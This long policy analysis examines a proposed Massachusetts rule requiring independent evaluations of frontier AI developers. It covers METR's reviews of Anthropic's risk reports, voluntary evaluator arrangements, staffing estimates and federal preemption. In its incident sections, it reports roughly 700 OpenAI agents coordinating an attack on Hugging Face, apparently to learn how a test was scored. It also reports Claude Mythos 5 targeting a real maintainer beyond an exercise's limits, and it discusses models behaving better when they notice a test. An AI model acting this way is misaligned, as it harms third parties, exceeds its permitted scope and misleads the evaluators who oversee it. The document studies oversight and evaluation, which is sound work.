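MHTC (2026), a business group for the state's technology sector, had a broader concern. On 31 July, it asked legislative leaders to reject provisions that would make Massachusetts "a regulatory outlier." The evaluation duty would fit that description, since no other state imposes one. But being an outlier would hurt the state only if companies responded to it, and the duty would fall on a handful of very large developers, not the start-ups that the state is trying to keep.

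### The case for outside evaluation

Brian Peters, Anthropic's head of government affairs for North America, explained the company's support at an Anthropic-sponsored Axios event in Boston on 29 September. "AI companies should not be grading their own homework," he said, according to Moberg. He wanted an independent evaluator to verify a company's claim that its technology is safe.

This argument holds even if companies are honest. A developer chooses its own tests, interprets the results and loses money if it delays a release, so it may miss a danger that someone with less at stake would look for. Larkfield AI, the invented company with the written virology exam, made that kind of mistake, which a compliance audit would have missed. Under the Senate text, the company could still choose its examiner and would usually pay for the work, so the examiner would not be fully independent.

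A dispute in September gave supporters an example of the problem with self-reporting, although it supports audits more than evaluations. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but had not done so for its new Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the accusation on 14 September. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke a promise, which is what a compliance auditor would look for. An evaluator would have assessed the loss-of-control risk independently, whether or not OpenAI published its own assessment.

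Finegold defends the proposal mainly by pointing to the absence of federal rules. At the Boston event he said that states should not have to pursue AI legislation, "but the federal government is not doing anything," so Massachusetts would keep going until a federal law was in place. He also noted that some leading AI companies had called for more unified safeguards. On his account, the state would be filling a gap temporarily, and both he and OpenAI ultimately want federal rules.

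The advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project also support the clause, and the Secure AI Project endorsed it in a letter to the conference committee. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, sees state laws as leverage in negotiations with Congress. In May, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* quoted him as saying that safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books." If Massachusetts already required evaluations, members of Congress who wanted to override state laws would have to offer advocates something comparable. If no state did, a federal disclosure requirement might look like a reasonable trade.

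Lehane expects a stricter state law to make a national standard harder to reach, while Wisor expects it to improve the national standard. Some events in 2026 fit Wisor's prediction. After Illinois passed its audit requirement, OpenAI wanted audits in federal law too, and by September it was supporting a federal measure that would require third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But this sequence does not show that Illinois caused OpenAI's shift, and several other events that summer could have changed the company's mind, including an attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

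Governor Healey, who could veto the clause, does not appear to have taken a public position on the evaluations. She left the safeguards out of her own bill and later called for federal regulation, which is consistent with either signing or rejecting a state law in the meantime. Ryan notes that Healey's office was trying to attract AI companies to the state while the Senate was writing rules for them.

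### Would evaluations delay new models?

The concern behind OpenAI's warning about cybersecurity models is reasonable. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a hospital or a software company fix them before criminals find them. If criminals can get a similar model elsewhere, defenders remain exposed while they wait for theirs. Colin Mahony, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, said at the Boston event that AI currently gives attackers the advantage, though defenders are also using it well.

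But the Senate text does not require an evaluation before a model is released. The only document tied to the release date is the transparency report, which California already requires.

The release of Claude Fable 5 shows how this would have worked. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* reports that Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, the day before the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on regulation. Suppose the evaluation rule had applied throughout 2026 and Anthropic's first 120 days had begun on 1 January.

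| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before or after the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | First evaluation due | 39 before |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 0 |
| 29 August | Second evaluation due | 81 after |
| 28 September | Public version of second evaluation due | 111 after |

This schedule would not have changed the release date. The rule is easier to criticize for acting too late, because the public might have used Fable 5 for 111 days before reading an independent evaluation of it. The first evaluators could have tested an unfinished version in April, but only if it was already among Anthropic's most capable models.

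WIRED reported that the Trump administration sent Anthropic an export control directive, and that the company responded by taking Fable 5 and another model, Mythos, offline for everyone. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. In the same weeks, Lehane complained that federal officials were testing models before they had finished writing the testing process. The worst delay of the summer thus came from the federal government, which OpenAI wants to put in charge, although a federal process with clear rules and deadlines might have prevented it.

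The evaluation rule could still cause delays indirectly, most likely through a shortage of staff time. An evaluator would need to question the same people who test a company's new model before release. Those people would also have to set up secure access, perhaps to a special version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. If Anthropic's cycle had begun in mid-February instead, its evaluation would have been due in mid-June, and the company would have been helping evaluators while preparing Fable 5.

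Such collisions would be fairly common. If an evaluation kept a company's safety staff busy for the last 30 days of each 120-day cycle and releases came at random, about one release in four would fall in a busy period. With 45 busy days, it would be three in eight. A large company could hire more people or have its evaluation done early. OpenAI's argument would be more persuasive if the company estimated how many employees an evaluation would occupy and for how long.

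Some companies might also choose to delay a release. Suppose a company is about to release a model when its evaluator mentions that the model seems more dangerous than the company thought. The law would let the company release it anyway, but the company could not safely tell customers that the risk was low. The ban on misleading statements excuses only claims that are reasonable and made in good faith, and the evaluator's warning would make that claim harder to defend. The company's lawyers might advise waiting until it and the evaluator had resolved their disagreement.

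Supporters of the clause want something close to that kind of delay. OpenAI itself dropped the release of a newer Astra model in late September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization, Parks reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (2026). The company evidently accepts that some models should wait, even ones customers would find useful. A delay caused by paperwork is harder to justify. The negotiators could reduce the risk of such delays by stating that no release has to wait for an evaluation, and by giving a company a few extra weeks when an evaluation falls due around a major launch.

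OpenAI's federal proposal would be more likely to delay a release than the Massachusetts one. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable models before companies release them. Its proposal would limit the delay by setting a legal deadline and letting the company release the model if CAISI missed it. Massachusetts would not need such a deadline, because companies could release models without waiting for an evaluation. OpenAI's two positions are consistent if its main worry is dealing with many separate reviewers, but they are hard to reconcile if its main worry is delay.

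### Could one evaluation satisfy several states?

States do not currently give developers conflicting orders, which weakens OpenAI's complaint about confusion. California and New York require no outside check, and Illinois will require only a compliance audit. A company that underwent evaluations in Massachusetts would have more work, but it would not break any other state's rules.

A single yearly audit could probably satisfy both Illinois and Massachusetts. In both states, the auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework and made the required disclosures. An auditor who has no financial interest in the company and doesn't depend on it could meet both states' independence rules. She could read the documents and interview the staff once, then write a separate section of her report for each statute. The company would have to file a certificate of independence in Massachusetts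 and make sure its framework covered everything either state requires.

An Illinois audit could not replace a Massachusetts evaluation, because it would not address how dangerous the models are. But a Massachusetts evaluation would be useful in other states. California requires large developers to describe how involved outside evaluators were in assessing a new model, and a company could refer to the Massachusetts report. Regulators in other states could also read the public version without paying for their own evaluation.

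If other states also required evaluations, developers might have to meet several sets of rules. Suppose New York required an evaluation every 90 days and defined a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, as an early version of its RAISE Act did. Larkfield could commission evaluations every 90 days, or four a year instead of three, and use the lower Massachusetts threshold of 50 people. The same reports could satisfy both states as long as the lists of dangers matched or the evaluator covered both. Satisfying both states would be much harder if New York insisted on choosing the evaluator, or if each state required a different test for the same danger. Two sets of evaluators might then reach different conclusions about one model, which could confuse readers but could also be more informative than a single outside opinion.

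In August 2025, before the Massachusetts dispute, OpenAI (2025) urged Governor Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. That approach would have gone too far for an evaluation requirement, because signing an agreement does not show what any particular test found. In its June 2026 proposal, the company made a more modest request for common standards that would make audits "interoperable" between jurisdictions.

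The Senate text lets a company follow equivalent federal rules for incident reports but not for evaluations, so a company that had just undergone thorough federal testing would still have to hire an evaluator for Massachusetts. The negotiators could let developers submit an evaluation done for another state or the federal government if it covered the same risks, met the same independence rules and was recent enough. This would answer much of OpenAI's objection while keeping the evaluations, but it would not satisfy a company that objected to the depth of the reviews.

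Lehane also wrote that a patchwork of differing laws confuses consumers and draws resources away from safety work, especially at start-ups. These objections are weaker here, because consumers would have nothing to file under chapter 93M and start-ups with revenue below $500 million would not need an evaluator.

### Should the testing be federal?

OpenAI's strongest argument may be about expertise. Some of the most important questions about a model concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the government classifies much of what is known about them. A private evaluator without access to that information might not recognize that a model had produced something dangerous, or might be alarmed by something well known to specialists. Lehane argues that federal experts have the access, resources and capacity for this work, and that states should not in effect make national security decisions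 for the whole country.

Under the Senate text, though, private specialists would test the models, not Massachusetts officials, and the attorney general would set standards for the specialists' qualifications. The specialists would not be making national security decisions, since the state could not stop a release on the basis of their findings. They would miss some things that a federal laboratory could find, but they could still examine many questions that do not depend on classified information, such as whether a model breaks into computers or evades its developer's monitoring.

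A private evaluation is also better than none while the federal system is being built. OpenAI proposes making CAISI's evaluations mandatory only once the office has enough expertise and capacity, and gives no date. Under both OpenAI's proposal for regular independent assessments and the Massachusetts clause, outsiders would examine models that a company uses internally and study how far AI is speeding up AI research. But OpenAI would have the assessors report to CAISI, which would use their findings to advise policymakers, while Massachusetts would have the evaluators publish a redacted report.

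A report to a federal office could include details that would be dangerous to publish. But a published report lets other researchers criticize the methods, and customers and journalists can read it even if the government at the time has no interest in acting on it.

If Congress eventually created a good federal system, it could override the Massachusetts rule, which by then would have cost the companies some money and produced a few years of experience with evaluations. Lehane worries that a tangle of state laws might instead discourage Congress from acting. That tangle is hypothetical, because only one state evaluation law has been proposed so far.

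### What each company stands to gain

If Massachusetts followed OpenAI's advice and passed an Illinois-style law, the company would undergo one outside review a year instead of the audit and about three evaluations required by the Senate text. Under the Senate text, an evaluator could also publish a negative judgment of OpenAI's models at a bad time for its business.

OpenAI's record on legal liability gives critics another reason for suspicion. Fortune (2026) reported that in April OpenAI backed an Illinois bill under which frontier developers would not have been liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card." By June, OpenAI was writing that liability rules should not give companies blanket protection. It had also supported an audit in Illinois that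 the technology trade group TechNet opposed, so it has not fought every rule that would apply to it.

Anthropic might gain from the clause in other ways. Its policy framework, Anthropic (2026), calls for developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, and the Senate text sets the limit at 180 days. If Anthropic designed its proposals around practices it already favored, it would find the resulting law easier to follow than a rival would. Business customers might also see the company asking for strict rules as the safest one to buy from.

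David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, goes further and calls Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture." Fortune (2026) reported in August that he thinks the company uses fear of AI to get rules that only it can easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open-source competitors. Fernandez finds it "hard to imagine a startup meeting" the $500 million revenue threshold, but WIRED names Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral as well-funded companies that could reach it fairly soon.

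Audits and evaluations would take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies that cross the threshold. If a year of them cost $5 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 percent of its revenue, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent. But OpenAI and Google would benefit from that difference at least as much as Anthropic, and they oppose the clause, so Sacks's theory explains Anthropic's support in Massachusetts rather poorly. Anthropic would also have to pay for evaluations of its own models, and a bad report would embarrass it more than most companies, given how it presents itself.

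Anthropic's employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees while lawmakers were considering the rules, according to *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026). That is a noticeable sum in state politics, and it is reasonable to ask who received it. Employees' donations are not the company's, though, and people who work on AI safety may support the same candidates as their employer because they agree with those candidates. The total alone does not show whether any of the six negotiators received a donation or was influenced by one.

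The company itself spends far more in Washington, where it put nearly $2 million into federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI did, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In October, Hashim responded to a leaked draft of Anthropic's federal AI bill with *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), which accused the company of putting business interests ahead of safety. Anthropic soon promised to revise the bill, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

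Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions, but those reasons do not settle whether evaluations are worthwhile. The strength of an argument about staff time or test quality does not depend on who makes it. Motives matter more for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as OpenAI's prediction of delays or Anthropic's assurance that the rules leave room for innovation.

### A power that Massachusetts would not have

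Anthropic supports the clause but also wants governments to have the power to intervene against dangerous AI, which the Senate text does not give Massachusetts. In Boston, Peters said that independent evaluation was not enough and that the government must also be able "to step in and do something about it." In June, Amodei had called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and for governments to be able to block dangerous systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

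This gap does not make Anthropic's position inconsistent. Fernandez told WIRED that the company would leave the power to block a release to the federal government, though he called the question "an evolving conversation." After the federal directive took its models offline, Anthropic argued that the government should block releases only through a fair and transparent evaluation process. The Massachusetts reports might supply evidence for such a process, but Congress would have to create the process itself. Until then, if an evaluator found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer would decide whether to keep selling the model.

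## Whether outside evaluators can do the work: the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Some opponents of the evaluation clause doubt that there are people competent to carry it out. In a letter to the economic development committee on 1 July 2026, six days before their letter to the House, the technology trade groups CCIA (2026) and SIIA wrote that "no credible or standardized ecosystem currently exists" for independent audits of frontier developers. They argued that auditors had no recognized certification, licenses or oversight, so companies would have to follow a process that the state had not yet built. They warned that the result might be "process for process's sake."

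The trade groups wanted Massachusetts to study the matter first, as Virginia and Connecticut had decided to do. Virginia's law requires a state department to examine whether independent organizations could check AI systems against standards for preventing injury and property damage. The department must find out whether objective measures of risk exist, what oversight would cost and whether the state could license such organizations. The trade groups said Massachusetts should likewise determine who the auditors would be, what standards they would apply and who would hold them accountable.

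Their letter was about the committee's June draft, which required only a yearly compliance audit. The objection applies more strongly to the evaluation that the Senate added three weeks later, because experts have no agreed method for judging how dangerous a model is.

Google makes this point when it says that no testing standards exist. Mittelsteadt, a researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told another Massachusetts committee that changes in technology make tests obsolete almost as soon as experts introduce them. He was discussing AI transparency rules in general, and expected states to end up with inconsistent measurements.

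Some evaluators share the concern about methods. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) says the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage. She writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

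But Cotra wants outsiders to investigate now, without waiting for standards, and to publish as much of their evidence as they can, because companies and scientists need to know what is happening before they can agree on rules. Publication would also let other researchers judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Cotra's order suits the Massachusetts clause better than the trade groups' does. The state could not block a release over an evaluator's findings, so a flawed method would do less damage than in a licensing system. Google's complaint about comparisons is still fair, because a rival whose evaluator used an easier test could look safer than Google without being so.

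### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic already publishes risk reports similar to those the Senate text would require, and METR has reviewed several of them, mainly testing whether the company's argument is sound. A Massachusetts evaluator would have to do that and also assess the models herself.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the risk that autonomous actions by the Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, and METR agreed that the risk was very low.

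METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no."

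METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

An independent evaluation should find this kind of problem, which a compliance audit could easily miss. Under the Senate text, a risk report must contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. METR found that one report failed a very similar test, even though the report's conclusion was probably correct.

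The disagreement over Anthropic's August report shows why evaluators need to see unredacted documents. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

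The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. A reader of the public report could not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

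METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but METR thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models, so METR's review may not have been the reason.

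Anthropic's report described its position as of 15 July, but METR's review did not appear until 113 days later, almost as long as the 120-day evaluation cycle proposed in Massachusetts. A Massachusetts evaluator would also have to test the developer's current models, so the resulting report would be less out of date than a review of the company's document alone.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a larger piece of work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It is the closest precedent for one of the evaluator's duties under the Senate text, assessing how far a developer's models can automate AI research.

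METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analyzing data. METR published the assessment a week after finishing the work and 85 days after starting it, so a study of this size could fit into a 120-day cycle.

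Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access unprecedented. But METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. Under the Massachusetts proposal, an evaluator would have a right to test the most capable models and to receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work.

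Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration but stressed that this was very uncertain.

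Part of the evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it tried other reasonable ways of analyzing the data, and 1.4 when it included models from other developers.

These results support Google's complaint about standards. One team could study a single company and find that progress had barely accelerated or had almost tripled, depending on its method. If Massachusetts had two evaluators who each published one number, the public might mistake a difference in method for a difference between companies. METR avoided this by giving the whole range and explaining the choices behind it. The Senate text requires evaluators to describe their methods, but not to show how the result would change under different ones. The attorney general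 could add that requirement when she writes her standards for evaluators.

Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of information are missing.

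The Senate text probably would not have made this evidence public, since it also allows redactions to protect trade secrets. A detailed account of how a company speeds up the training of its models is close to a core example of a trade secret, and a public report probably could not reveal such methods without helping competitors. It might be better to require that the attorney general receive the full evaluation, so that her staff could check whether the evidence supports the published findings.

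Anthropic also limited what METR could assess. It had planned to let METR check how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, but it ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion. Under the Senate text, METR could have argued that it needed this information to assess catastrophic risk. Anthropic might have answered that how a company divides its computing power is weak evidence of what a particular model can do. The legal right to "reasonably necessary" materials would strengthen an evaluator's position but would not settle every dispute.

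METR took no payment but still faced other pressures. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also noted that companies might give it less access in future if it criticized their redactions. The Senate text would require evaluators to disclose a conflict like the job offer. Cusack's House amendment would have gone further and made evaluators wait a year before joining the developer. This case suggests that the conference committee should consider restoring that waiting period.

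### What investigators learned from two incidents

Outside evaluators have also investigated incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved, as described in InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

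METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face through a shared message board. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. People outside OpenAI could have seen the damage, but only someone with access to the company's records could have investigated the motive.

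Cotra, one of the investigators, says a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. The team described its methods but did not publish its code or prompts. The result is still much more open than the one at Anthropic, probably because describing how agents misbehaved reveals less about how to build better models.

The Senate text would not require an investigation like this. The next evaluator might study the incident, but would have no special duty to do so and might arrive almost four months later. The negotiators could add a requirement for an extra evaluation after the most serious events, limited to the incident.

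The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had to investigate an incident in one of its own tests. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity exercise and targeted a real software project and its maintainer. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny.

For its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute replayed the scenario with changes to see what affected the model's behavior. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately about the same conduct, the model often said it would be harmful. Repeated tests of its behavior were therefore much more useful than interviews alone, which would have reassured an evaluator.

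Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer than Mythos 5, or they may behave better when they notice a test. Researchers call the ability to notice a test evaluation awareness. METR had raised the issue in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to PulseAugur, a news aggregator.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose evaluators run 100 trials of Heron, a model made by Larkfield AI, and it does something dangerous in 5 of them. In 80 of the other trials, Heron remarks that it is probably being tested. The evaluators could report a rate of 5 percent, but all 5 dangerous trials are among the 20 without such a remark, where the rate is 25 percent. Even that might be too low, because Heron could have recognized some of those tests without saying so.

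Evaluators can reduce this problem by studying what a model does in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. They can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Both methods require access to company records as well as to the model. A Massachusetts evaluator would therefore have good grounds to argue that logs of internal use are "reasonably necessary."

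The British incident also shows that evaluators can create risks. The institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Evaluators may also hold secrets that attackers want. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Companies therefore have a reasonable case for requiring evaluators to work on company premises. The attorney general's standards should cover the safety of tests as well as evaluators' qualifications.

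### The voluntary arrangements of autumn 2026

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a six-member METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

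OpenAI announced its own program in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Massachusetts Senate text |
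|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Depends on the agreed scope | All reasonably necessary materials, and the most capable models |
| Veto over publication | None | None, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | None |
| Deadline for publication | Not set by law | Not set by law | 30 days after the company receives the report |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Allowed on listed grounds, including trade secrets |
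| Must continue | No legal duty | No legal duty | At least every 120 days |

These terms are much better for evaluators than some earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and METR did not change any conclusions. But in a case like this, a reader has to rely partly on the company's restraint, because the agreement gave little protection.

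METR also ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR studied whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions.

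Unlike the Anthropic arrangement, the Senate text would not give evaluators a continuing place inside the company. An evaluator who works there every day may notice problems that nobody would think to ask about in a formal request for documents. But she may also come to see the people she evaluates as colleagues, which would make it harder to stay independent. Periodic evaluations by someone else could be a useful check on a permanent team.

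Anthropic says evaluators should not own any of its equity, which is a slightly stricter standard for independence than the Senate text sets. Many of METR's assessments would otherwise fit the Massachusetts rules quite well. Anthropic would still have to make sure its evaluators together covered every catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, since METR's recent work has mostly concerned AI agents and automated research.

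The largest difference is that a developer could not withdraw from the Massachusetts system. Even a company that welcomes scrutiny may leave it to someone's discretion. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but did not. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway. Under the Senate text, outsiders would review every risk report, including those from developers that had never invited outside review. The effect of this legal duty depends partly on whether the negotiators repair the penalty clause.

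### How many evaluators Massachusetts would need

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would each need about three evaluations a year, or about nine in total. If the clause eventually covered eight developers, the total would be about 24. The table assumes that each evaluation has four parts, covering weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control, and automated AI research.

METR's recent work suggests a range for the time each part might take. In the smallest comparable project with a stated length on METR's list of its publications, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to find weaknesses in some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, which is three person-weeks if the employee worked on it full time. The assessment at Anthropic took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 27.5 person-weeks. The staffing figures assume each person works 46 weeks a year.

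| | Three developers | Eight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations a year | 9 | 24 |
| Separate parts a year | 36 | 96 |
| Full-time staff, at 3 person-weeks per part | 2 | 6 |
| Full-time staff, at 27.5 person-weeks per part | 22 | 57 |
| Staff needed if every long evaluation ran in the same 11 weeks | 30 | 80 |

Every company that already qualified when the law took effect would have the same first deadline, so evaluators might be extremely busy for three months and have little to do in the fourth. The attorney general or the legislature could spread out the work by giving companies different starting dates.

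These estimates are rough. Trials in which people attempt laboratory tasks with a model's help could take longer than METR's study of records and interviews. But an evaluator who returned to the same company every four months could reuse earlier tests and would not have to learn its systems again. The estimates also leave out the compliance audits, which would need three to eight teams a year, though ordinary auditing firms could supply them.

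Existing organizations could probably handle the workload in the lower estimates. Besides the pilot, METR published at least ten assessments of particular companies or their models in the year to 5 November 2026, seven on Anthropic and three on OpenAI. Many were much narrower than a Massachusetts evaluation, so they cannot be compared one for one with the total of nine, but METR is a single nonprofit and did them while also running a research program.

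Money should not be the main obstacle. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, including computing and overhead, 22 would cost $11 million a year and 57 would cost $28.5 million. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months before August 2026. The Senate text would also let evaluators charge developers market rates.

Finding enough independent people would be harder. Anthropic works with METR, the biological-risk nonprofit SecureBio, and Accenture, a large consulting firm. OpenAI's other three assessors and Redwood Research bring the total to seven organizations outside government, but they do not all study the same dangers. If only one or two could properly test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, every developer would depend on them, and an evaluator with a conflict of interest would be difficult to replace.

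The developers also recruit from the same small group of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment on California's law, says the state will need to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. By the time it appeared, one of its thirteen authors had joined Anthropic, another had moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI. These moves were legitimate, but they show how easily a developer could hire the people who might otherwise examine it.

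The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, asks developers to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, but it allows for a possible shortage of evaluators. A developer can go without independent evaluators if it searches early and cannot find anyone suitable, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees the code.

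The code is more useful to Massachusetts as a drafting example than as proof that enough evaluators exist. OpenAI and Google have accepted outside evaluation under the code, but its rules are more flexible than a fixed 120-day cycle. An exception for a genuine shortage of evaluators would answer part of the trade groups' objection without removing the duty. It would need limits, or a developer could reject every evaluator it found inconvenient. Massachusetts might require the developer to advertise the work publicly and the attorney general to confirm that no qualified evaluator was available.

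A gradual start would also help. Developers could undergo one evaluation in the first year and move to the 120-day schedule after the attorney general had published her standards. Evaluators would have time to hire staff, and the state would learn what evaluations actually cost. The trade groups want a study to establish whether the system can work, but many of their questions, such as how long an evaluation takes and whether two evaluators would agree, are difficult to answer without doing some evaluations.

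## Federal proposals and the unfinished negotiation, October to December 2026

Congress could override the evaluation requirement even if Massachusetts enacts it. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which is called preemption. A federal law can name the state rules it displaces. If it names none, a court may still set a state rule aside because nobody could obey both laws, or because the state rule obstructs Congress's purpose.

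The effect of a federal law on the Massachusetts proposal would depend on whether Congress set a minimum that states could exceed or a maximum that they could not. Suppose the law required one independent evaluation a year. If that were a minimum, Massachusetts could still require one every 120 days, and Larkfield AI, the invented company, would have about three a year. If it were a maximum, Larkfield would have one, and the attorney general could not enforce the state's schedule.

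### Attempts to override state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. That autumn, Republican leaders in the House tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes, but the final text left preemption out.

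President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. It directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court that a Massachusetts law was invalid on some other ground. It might argue that the evaluation clause burdens commerce between states, but that argument looks fairly weak because the clause treats developers inside and outside Massachusetts alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's pork rules, which raised costs for farmers in other states.

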